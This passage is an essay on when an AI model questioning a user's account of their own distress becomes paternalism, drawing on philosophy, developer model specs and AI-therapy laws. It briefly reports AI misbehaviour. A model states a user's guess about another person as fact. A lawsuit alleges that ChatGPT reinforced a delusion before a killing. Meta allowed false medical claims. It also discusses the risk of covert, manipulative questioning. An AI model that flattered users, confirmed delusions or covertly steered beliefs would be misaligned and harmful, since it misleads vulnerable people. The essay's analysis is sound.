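In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argues that people can be paternalistic merely by giving good reasons. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, retells Tsai's main example. Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will think it through properly. She has another month to decide, but that same evening he presents her with income statistics, job-placement data and testimonials, all of which may be true.

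Tsai holds that giving reasons is paternalistic when these conditions hold together:

1. Peter distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh evidence for herself in a way that serves her well-being.
2. He conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. He intrudes on her thinking, so that she can't work through the reasons independently and make the decision fully her own.

Suppose the student in example A writes to an assistant an hour after getting her result, and it replies with six paragraphs about revision techniques, exam nerves and how little one result proves. The assistant assumes she wouldn't have thought of these things, the length and timing of its reply make this obvious, and it gives her several explanations before she has had time to find her own. The reply seems to meet all three conditions, even if every paragraph is correct. If the assistant asked how the exam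 went instead, it would leave the thinking to her.

Example B is harder. If the speaker is deciding whether to leave, a list of reasons why her partner might be under stress would crowd her thinking about something much more personal than revision. LSE's *Identity Threat* argues that the closer interference comes to people's understanding of what they value and why, the more reason they have to resent it. Yet a list of the signs of coercive control would crowd her thinking just as much, and she may badly need it. Tsai's conditions alone don't determine whether an assistant should send either list.

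Galley objects that each condition comes in degrees. We wouldn't offer someone a reason if we fully trusted them to have thought of it already, so all persuasion involves a little distrust. On this view, Peter's mistakes were to argue too much and with too much certainty, and to refuse to let Claire persuade him in return. He could have mentioned one article she might have missed and listened to her answer. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, likewise argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion.

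These objections are convincing about Peter, but assistants easily repeat his mistakes. They can write six paragraphs as easily as one sentence, and the chatbots in Scholich's comparison were much wordier than the therapists. Some users also treat assistants as authorities. *The Agony of Opacity*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, cites an interviewee who said of ChatGPT's advice, "it's pure science", and research suggesting that people in acute distress more readily accept new information as fact. An assistant could hedge, as Tsai recommends, by saying, "You know him and I don't, so tell me if this is wrong."

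*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that giving someone reasons can be objectionable, but argues that what makes it wrong is going against the person's will. If the student writes "please just listen", even one excellent reason goes against her will. Six paragraphs don't if she begged the assistant to list everything that might have gone wrong, though they may still crowd out her own thinking.

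### Interfering for the sake of the truth

Some philosophers defend interfering with how people form their beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in 1991. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020) defines it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good, usually to help them believe what is true. In one of Goldman's examples, courts keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors because it might bias them.

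In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that we need paternalistic practices because people overrate their own reasoning, and so don't see why they need correcting even when they can see why others do. This describes people's explanations of their own suffering rather well, since a person who is sure why she is miserable has no reason to ask anyone to check.

Defenders also set limits. Goldman considers who controls the information, how much power they have, how far their control extends and what rights people have. Ahlstrom-Vij adds two conditions. Roughly, the epistemic reasons for interfering must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and the evidence must make it highly likely that people will end up better informed as a result.

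An assistant will usually fail the second condition when it disputes a user's account of what a partner or manager did, but it may meet it when it disputes a general claim. Wide knowledge of psychology may also not be enough to justify interfering. In *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, Croce disputes Goldman's view that expertise justifies it.

Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds that changing one belief can distort a person's reasoning about others, so anyone who interferes needs to be in an unusually strong position to judge. If an assistant convinces the speaker in example B that her partner's silences come from stress, she may then attribute the missing bank card to stress too.

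The comparison with jurors also has a weakness. As Bernal and Axtell note, people who serve on juries accept the role and its rules, whereas someone who tells an assistant about a miserable marriage has accepted no such thing. Fabien Medvecky, a contributor to their book, would reply that this objection assumes people can and want to find things out without interference. He thinks we influence one another's beliefs all the time and should distrust communication that ignores this. If he is right, a question is not a special kind of interference, and a sympathetic reply needs justifying too.

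Epistemic paternalism can only justify replies that make beliefs more accurate, so it can't justify cheering up the man in example D with a false explanation.

### Disputing an explanation or treating it as a symptom

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes we can take to another person. In the participant attitude, we deal with them as a fellow human being whom we can thank, resent, forgive and argue with. In the objective attitude, we see them as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. If our attitude is wholly objective, we can talk to the person but can at most pretend to reason with them.

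If an assistant tells the student in example A, "I don't think one exam can show that," it disputes her explanation, and she can answer by describing the other exams she has failed. If it says, "That's your depression talking," it treats her explanation as a symptom. She can hardly answer that, because any protest may also count as depression talking.

Friendly questions can conceal the objective attitude. If an assistant has classed a user's belief as a distortion and no answer of hers could change that, it is only pretending to reason with her when it asks Socratic questions. Pendse and colleagues worry that users would feel manipulated if they could read an assistant's working notes and found a plan to shift their beliefs. Their worry suggests that if a question would feel like manipulation once the user knew why the assistant asked it, the assistant was probably managing her.

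The two attitudes can mix, as Strawson acknowledged. A psychoanalyst partly suspends ordinary reactions to a patient in order to make that suspension less necessary. Seeing a remark as the effect of a mood can also be kind. Galley describes an example by Mark Schroeder, whose wife comments on the jasmine he is growing. He belittles her if he attributes her praise to a good mood, but if she criticizes the jasmine after a bad day at work, it is more charitable to attribute the criticism to her day.

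The student's "always will be" may be like the criticism, a remark she wouldn't stand by next week. An assistant could say, "A bad day can make a setback look permanent. Does that fit, or have you thought this for a long time?" She can say no. Saying the same thing to the man in example D would be much less charitable, because he has reasons for his belief about his manager and presumably wants others to consider them.

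### When agreement is disrespectful

Galley argues that saying nothing about the cause can also be paternalistic. He imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a pregnant waitress called Rebecca. She tells him she will refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David wants to show her the evidence from his lecture, but he decides she is incapable of weighing it and keeps quiet.

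According to Galley, David is paternalistic because he doesn't trust Rebecca's ability to engage with his reasons, so he withholds them and puts his own judgement of her competence above hers. Galley builds on Seana Shiffrin's example of a woman who refuses to help a friend with his carpentry because she thinks he should learn independence. She is being paternalistic if she just refuses, but not if she tells him her reason and persuades him.

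Example C fits this argument well. An assistant has good evidence that people with depression can do things that help. If it offers only sympathy because it assumes a depressed person couldn't bear disagreement, it treats the speaker as too fragile to reason with. The speaker also arguably has a right to know that effective treatments exist, so silence may fit Dworkin's definition of paternalism better than a question does. Saying "You're right, nothing you do would help" to keep the peace would be worse, because lying is one of his clear cases of interference.

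Galley, writing about moral and political disagreement, accepts that people often have innocent reasons to keep quiet. They may lack evidence, hardly know the other person or see that it is a bad moment, such as when Rebecca is busy serving tables. An assistant usually lacks evidence in example B, so it doesn't insult the speaker by offering no opinion of her partner. It would not have that excuse if it formed a view and hid it because she seemed too upset to think.

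He is also suspicious of people who act sympathetic to make someone easier to persuade. This could count against the common advice to validate a feeling before questioning its cause. But the student's disappointment deserves sympathy whether or not the assistant asks anything, so the sympathy needn't be a tactic.

### What changes the answer

Someone who writes "Am I being unfair to him?" has asked for her explanation to be questioned, so questioning it isn't paternalistic. Someone who says she only wants to vent has refused. Most users do neither, and Dworkin's second condition is met whenever the person hasn't consented, even if she hasn't objected. A question the user can easily decline is therefore safer than an argument she must read before she can object.

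Users can also consent in advance. Several people in Vecchione's study had written standing instructions against flattery, and an assistant that challenges them is doing what they asked. But someone who invited disagreement when she was calm may not want it on the night her partner leaves. If she then asks the assistant to stop, that request should normally count for more than her earlier instruction.

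Severe risk is the main exception. Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge who doesn't understand our warnings. Even a "soft" paternalist, who would let him cross if he knew the danger, would stop him long enough to find out whether he does. Asking a question is much milder than grabbing someone, so an assistant needs little justification for asking about suicide or violence, even if the user has said she only wants to be heard. Dworkin adds that people who know they are prone to depression might agree beforehand to brief interventions to prevent suicide. But danger doesn't give an assistant better evidence about what is causing the user's suffering, and the man in example D may be right about his employer even if he is suicidal.

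With children, whoever objects to paternalism has to justify the objection. Strawson describes the treatment of a child as a compromise that keeps moving towards the treatment of an adult, so a 16-year-old has a stronger claim than a ten-year-old to hear why the assistant is asking, though assistants often don't know a user's age. Having more licence to guide children is no reason to believe them less, and a girl who says her teacher is hurting her needs someone to take that seriously.

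The number of users matters too. A man with a pet theory about narcissists can mislead only his friends. If the 10% of US adults who use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew, all used one assistant, it would reach more than 25 million people. If it routinely questioned their explanations and talked one in a hundred of them out of a true one, it would mislead about 250,000 people. Goldman's concern about the power of whoever controls information applies especially strongly here.

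*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that paternalism by the state carries less risk of stigma than paternalism between individuals, because laws distinguish less between one person and another. Similarly, if an assistant follows a general rule of asking everyone what happened, nobody has reason to think it singled her out as irrational. The same article warns of policy-makers who feel superior to the people they protect, and developers could feel that way about users. But an assistant that agrees by default also influences its users, since, as Thaler and Sunstein point out, any way of presenting choices makes some of them more likely.

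### Asking what help the user wants

Pendse and colleagues propose a way to help people in distress without taking over their thinking, which they call reflective interpretability. They want users to understand where an assistant's replies come from, to know what help it can't give, and to reflect on its replies instead of treating them as instructions. They borrow four practices from mental health care:

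- Role induction: when a conversation turns to mental health, the assistant explains its role and limits, asks what kind of support the user wants and keeps to the answer.
- Advance directives: users who opt in describe what a crisis looks like for them and what would help, such as extra reality-checking or a reminder to talk to someone they trust.
- Titration: the assistant regularly asks what is helping and adjusts, much as a psychiatrist adjusts a dose.
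- Recourse: users can report a harmful conversation, and a team investigates and tells them what went wrong.

The first two practices directly address the problem of unasked questioning by giving the user a chance to ask for it. In example B, the assistant might say, "Would it help more if I listened, or if we went through what's been happening?" The proposal also encourages users to question the assistant's explanations, which is sensible when the assistant knows so little about their lives.

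Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal's extra steps could drive some people away, since people like chatbots partly because they are effortless, and that researchers still need to test the design. Telling users how a reply was produced might even make them trust it more and check it less. Titration relies on users to say what is helping, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. An assistant that adjusted to such feedback could end up endorsing everything. The proposal also requires somebody to decide which interpretations promote a user's long-term well-being.

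The simplest part is to ask people what they want when they start to describe a trouble, which takes one sentence and avoids most of these problems. It still needs an exception for danger, because someone who only wants to be heard may then mention that her partner frightens her. Researchers could test it by adding a fourth group to the missing trial of reply styles and having the assistant first ask people in that group which style they would like.

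## What do developers' rules and the law ask of an assistant?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how they want their assistants to behave. Both companies want an assistant that doesn't flatter users or make up their minds for them. That leaves a lot to the assistant's judgement when someone gives a doubtful explanation of their suffering. The law mostly leaves it to judgement too, because the US states that regulate AI therapy have focused more on who may offer it than on what an assistant tells users about their beliefs.

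Models don't always meet the goals these documents set. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules. GPT-5.6 sometimes states a user's guess about another person as fact, which may be an example.

### From leaving beliefs alone to seeking the truth

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI wanted the assistant to inform people without trying to influence them. In the draft's example, a user says the Earth is flat. The assistant states the scientific consensus once, and when the user insists, it replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

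Under that rule, an assistant could have told the student in example A that one exam can't show she is stupid, but it should have dropped the subject if she disagreed. This would have prevented the kind of argument that makes people defend a belief harder. But the rule also made changing someone's mind sound wrong in itself. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that it is good if accurate information changes someone's mind. A reader there suggested that the model should separate factual claims from value judgements. In example B, the assistant would then treat what the partner did and whether the speaker should put up with it as separate questions.

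OpenAI dropped the default in February 2025 and added a chapter called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the assistant should help users make their own best decisions without an agenda of its own, while clarifying assumptions and giving critical feedback where appropriate. Under the new rules on sycophancy, it shouldn't change its account of the facts to suit a user's phrasing. It can ask about a user's opinion or sympathise with it, but shouldn't adopt it just to be agreeable. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the aim of making models act like "a firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise.

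This rule works well when the assistant has good grounds for a view, as it does about the "so" in example C. It helps less with example B, because the assistant has no well-founded view of the partner, and a rule against changing its position to please her doesn't supply one.

### Distress and delusions

OpenAI has also given its models rules for users in distress. In an example from the 2024 draft, a user writes that they feel really depressed, don't want to talk to anyone and just want to feel better. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant expresses sympathy, mentions that talking to a friend or a professional can help, suggests small things such as rest or a walk, and offers to listen. In the reply marked as worse, the assistant says it can't help and sends the user elsewhere. The assistant doesn't guess why the user is depressed in either reply. The 2025 versions added that the assistant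 should acknowledge feelings and avoid making assumptions about the user's situation. An assistant would break that rule by saying "he's probably just stressed" or "he clearly doesn't respect you" about someone the user mentions.

In October 2025, OpenAI extended its section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new examples show the model acknowledging feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". An OpenAI announcement from the same day includes a sample conversation with someone who believes that planes flying over the house are stealing their thoughts. The assistant replies that this sounds frightening, then says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts.

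That reply validates the user's feeling but contradicts their explanation of it. But managers do sometimes try to get rid of people, so an assistant would seriously wrong the man in example D if it treated his suspicions like the belief about the planes.

The same update added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, with examples about relationship advice and loneliness. It is meant to stop the assistant from encouraging isolation or emotional dependence. The section gives the assistant in example B a reason not to tell the user to leave a partner who is merely inattentive, but it would not be a good reason to defend a partner who is dangerous.

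OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. Under these, the assistant should encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there are credible signs of danger. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This change is the most relevant to ordinary mistaken explanations. For example, "My partner is a narcissist" may be true, but it is an unsupported premise until the speaker says what the partner does.

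### The 2026 Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style instructions, so the assistant's manner should now depend more on each user's preferences.

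The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the tension between helping someone think and thinking for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more slowly. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it mustn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself.

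The man in example D might write such an email to his manager. Under this rule the assistant could ask, "Do you want to send this tonight, or sleep on it?" It shouldn't soften his accusation without telling him because it expects him to be calmer by morning. The rule concerns his actions, though, and is harder to apply to his beliefs. An assistant that predicts he will one day see his manager differently may be wrong about the manager.

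Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so neither a model nor a reader learns from them what to do in hard cases. Most doubtful explanations of suffering are hard cases. Reasonable people disagree about whether to question the word "narcissist", for example, though nearly everyone would agree about the planes.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its general-purpose Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now, and not to flatter them or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

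Anthropic sets limits on this concern for people's welfare. It calls flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns corrosive, but it also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. That test would rule out friendly questions secretly meant to talk the man in example D out of his complaint.

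Users can change some of Claude's habits. For example, someone who only wants to vent can ask it to stop suggesting professional help, and it can do so unless there are signs of risk. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and look for the best reply across all of them. In example B, the senders would include people with thoughtless partners and people with violent ones. An open question about what has been happening suits both, but "he may just be stressed" could endanger those with violent partners.

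The constitution contains little about delusions in particular, but Anthropic covers them in the instructions its apps give Claude. In the late 2025 instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told the model not to reinforce beliefs that seemed to come from mania or psychosis, to share its concerns openly, and to avoid reflective listening that amplifies negative feelings. The last instruction is a useful warning because counsellors who use motivational interviewing rely on reflective listening, but repeating someone's despair back to them can deepen it.

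### The owner whose pet died

The constitution's discussion of honesty includes a case close to example A. A pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and its owner asks whether they could have done something differently.

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow, and doesn't allow it even the white lie of pretending to like a present. So Claude shouldn't tell someone whose pet died of a preventable illness that nothing could have been done, though a kind friend might. It can instead point out that what is clear in hindsight wasn't clear to the owner at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared.

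This reply separates two questions that people who blame themselves tend to merge. An earlier visit to the vet might well have saved the animal, but whether the owner was negligent depends on what they could have known at the time. The owner can keep a true belief about the cause and still judge themselves less harshly. Therapists who treat survivors of violence separate hindsight from blame in a similar way.

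The reply has two weaknesses. First, if the dog had been limping for a month and the owner had ignored it, saying that the illness was visible only in hindsight would be another false reassurance. Claude would have to ask what the owner had noticed, or leave the remark out. Second, the owner may notice that Claude hasn't answered a direct question. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid being deliberately vague, so if the owner asks again, Claude should say something like, "Possibly, yes. Earlier treatment sometimes works. But you were deciding without knowing what you know now."

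The owner also asked a question, which most people who explain their suffering don't do. For the student in example A, the case mainly shows what to avoid. Telling the student "You're definitely not stupid" would be like telling the owner "nothing could have been done". The assistant could instead say "One exam can't tell you that", which is both kind and true.

### Other developers

In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. Google's public policy guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents. They prohibit Gemini from giving instructions for self-harm, or medical information that conflicts with the scientific consensus and could seriously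 harm someone. The second rule might stop Gemini from agreeing that nothing helps depression, but it doesn't apply to a user's theory about her partner.

Meta's internal standards were even looser when Reuters reported on them in August 2025. They allowed a chatbot to say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because no policy required its information to be accurate. A company without that requirement has no principled reason to correct the speaker in example C either.

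### The four statements under these rules

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discusses these four statements, so the table shows what their general rules seem to imply.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I'm stupid and always will be" | Don't agree to please her; help her reflect | Don't reassure her falsely; choose a true and kind emphasis | Whether to mention revision if she hasn't asked |
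| B: "My partner is a narcissist" | Don't treat an unsupported premise as fact | Don't flatter; consider everyone who might write this | Whether to question the word or leave it |
| C: "Nothing I do matters" | Mention relevant information she may have overlooked | Volunteer useful information, unless something outweighs this | How soon to correct her |
| D: "My employer discriminates against me" | Assume neither that he is right nor that he is wrong | Respect his right to decide what to do | How much evidence justifies agreeing |

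The companies come closest to a definite answer in example C, where the assistant has strong evidence about people in general. Even there, Anthropic gives Claude some reason to wait. It describes a person with a difficult diagnosis who may want to talk about it without hearing the odds that a treatment will work, and says Claude should gently find out what they want to know. The speaker in example C might also want to talk first, but there is less reason to hold back the facts because they would be encouraging.

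Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules would probably produce similar replies to all four statements. They differ more in how much they rely on the assistant's judgment of someone's welfare. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's long-term flourishing, which could lead it to question a bleak belief sooner. OpenAI ties its model more closely to what the user intends. But someone who writes example B rarely says what she wants, so a model that follows OpenAI's rules still has to guess whether she wants to be heard or helped to think, and neither company's general rules require the assistant to ask her.

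### When does a conversation become therapy?

Illinois passed the best-known law on AI therapy in August 2025. The law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

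The law defines therapeutic communication as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. It lists examples, including:

- talking with clients in order to understand or reflect their thoughts, feelings or experiences
- giving guidance or strategies designed to improve mental health
- offering support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress
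- giving feedback on behaviour to promote psychological growth

An assistant that helps the student in example A reconsider "I'm stupid" does several of these things. So does one that only comforts her, because the list includes empathy. Telling an assistant to sympathise and never ask questions therefore wouldn't make it safer under this definition.

But a chat at home is hardly a clinical or professional setting, and the rule about therapeutic communication applies to licensed professionals. The ban on offering therapy is a greater risk for a company that runs a general assistant. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" is a broad word. The company could reply that it offers a general tool and doesn't present it as therapy. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling, and public self-help materials that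 don't claim to be therapy, though a conversation may not count as "materials".

The law therefore probably doesn't cover a general assistant that occasionally suggests another way of seeing a failed exam, though the wording is open to dispute. The law would be more likely to cover the breakup app overit, because the app follows a method from cognitive therapy and people use it to feel better.

Nevada's 2025 law forbids companies from supplying AI specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. This wording favours general assistants, unless a developer trains one to carry out a course of therapy. Utah regulates a chatbot as a mental health chatbot if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, so users' beliefs matter as well as the company's claims. Utah allows these chatbots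 but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it protects what users tell them.

Two California laws took effect in January 2026. The first prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. An assistant could break this law by telling the man in example D, "As your therapist, I think this is a cognitive distortion," but not by expressing the same doubt without the false title. The second requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. Neither law covers whether an assistant should accept a user's account of her own troubles.

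The European Union comes closer to regulating how an AI changes someone's mind. Its AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a concealed campaign to persuade the speaker in example B to stay with a violent man, but it would not cover a sincere question about the exam. According to the Act's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment, and the patient's explicit consent is one example of what makes such treatment acceptable.

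American courts may have to decide what a company owes people when its assistant agrees with a false explanation. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI after her son killed her and himself. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him through a printer. A ruling might establish a duty not to confirm delusions, but it would offer little guidance on ordinary complaints about a partner or a manager, where the user may well be right.
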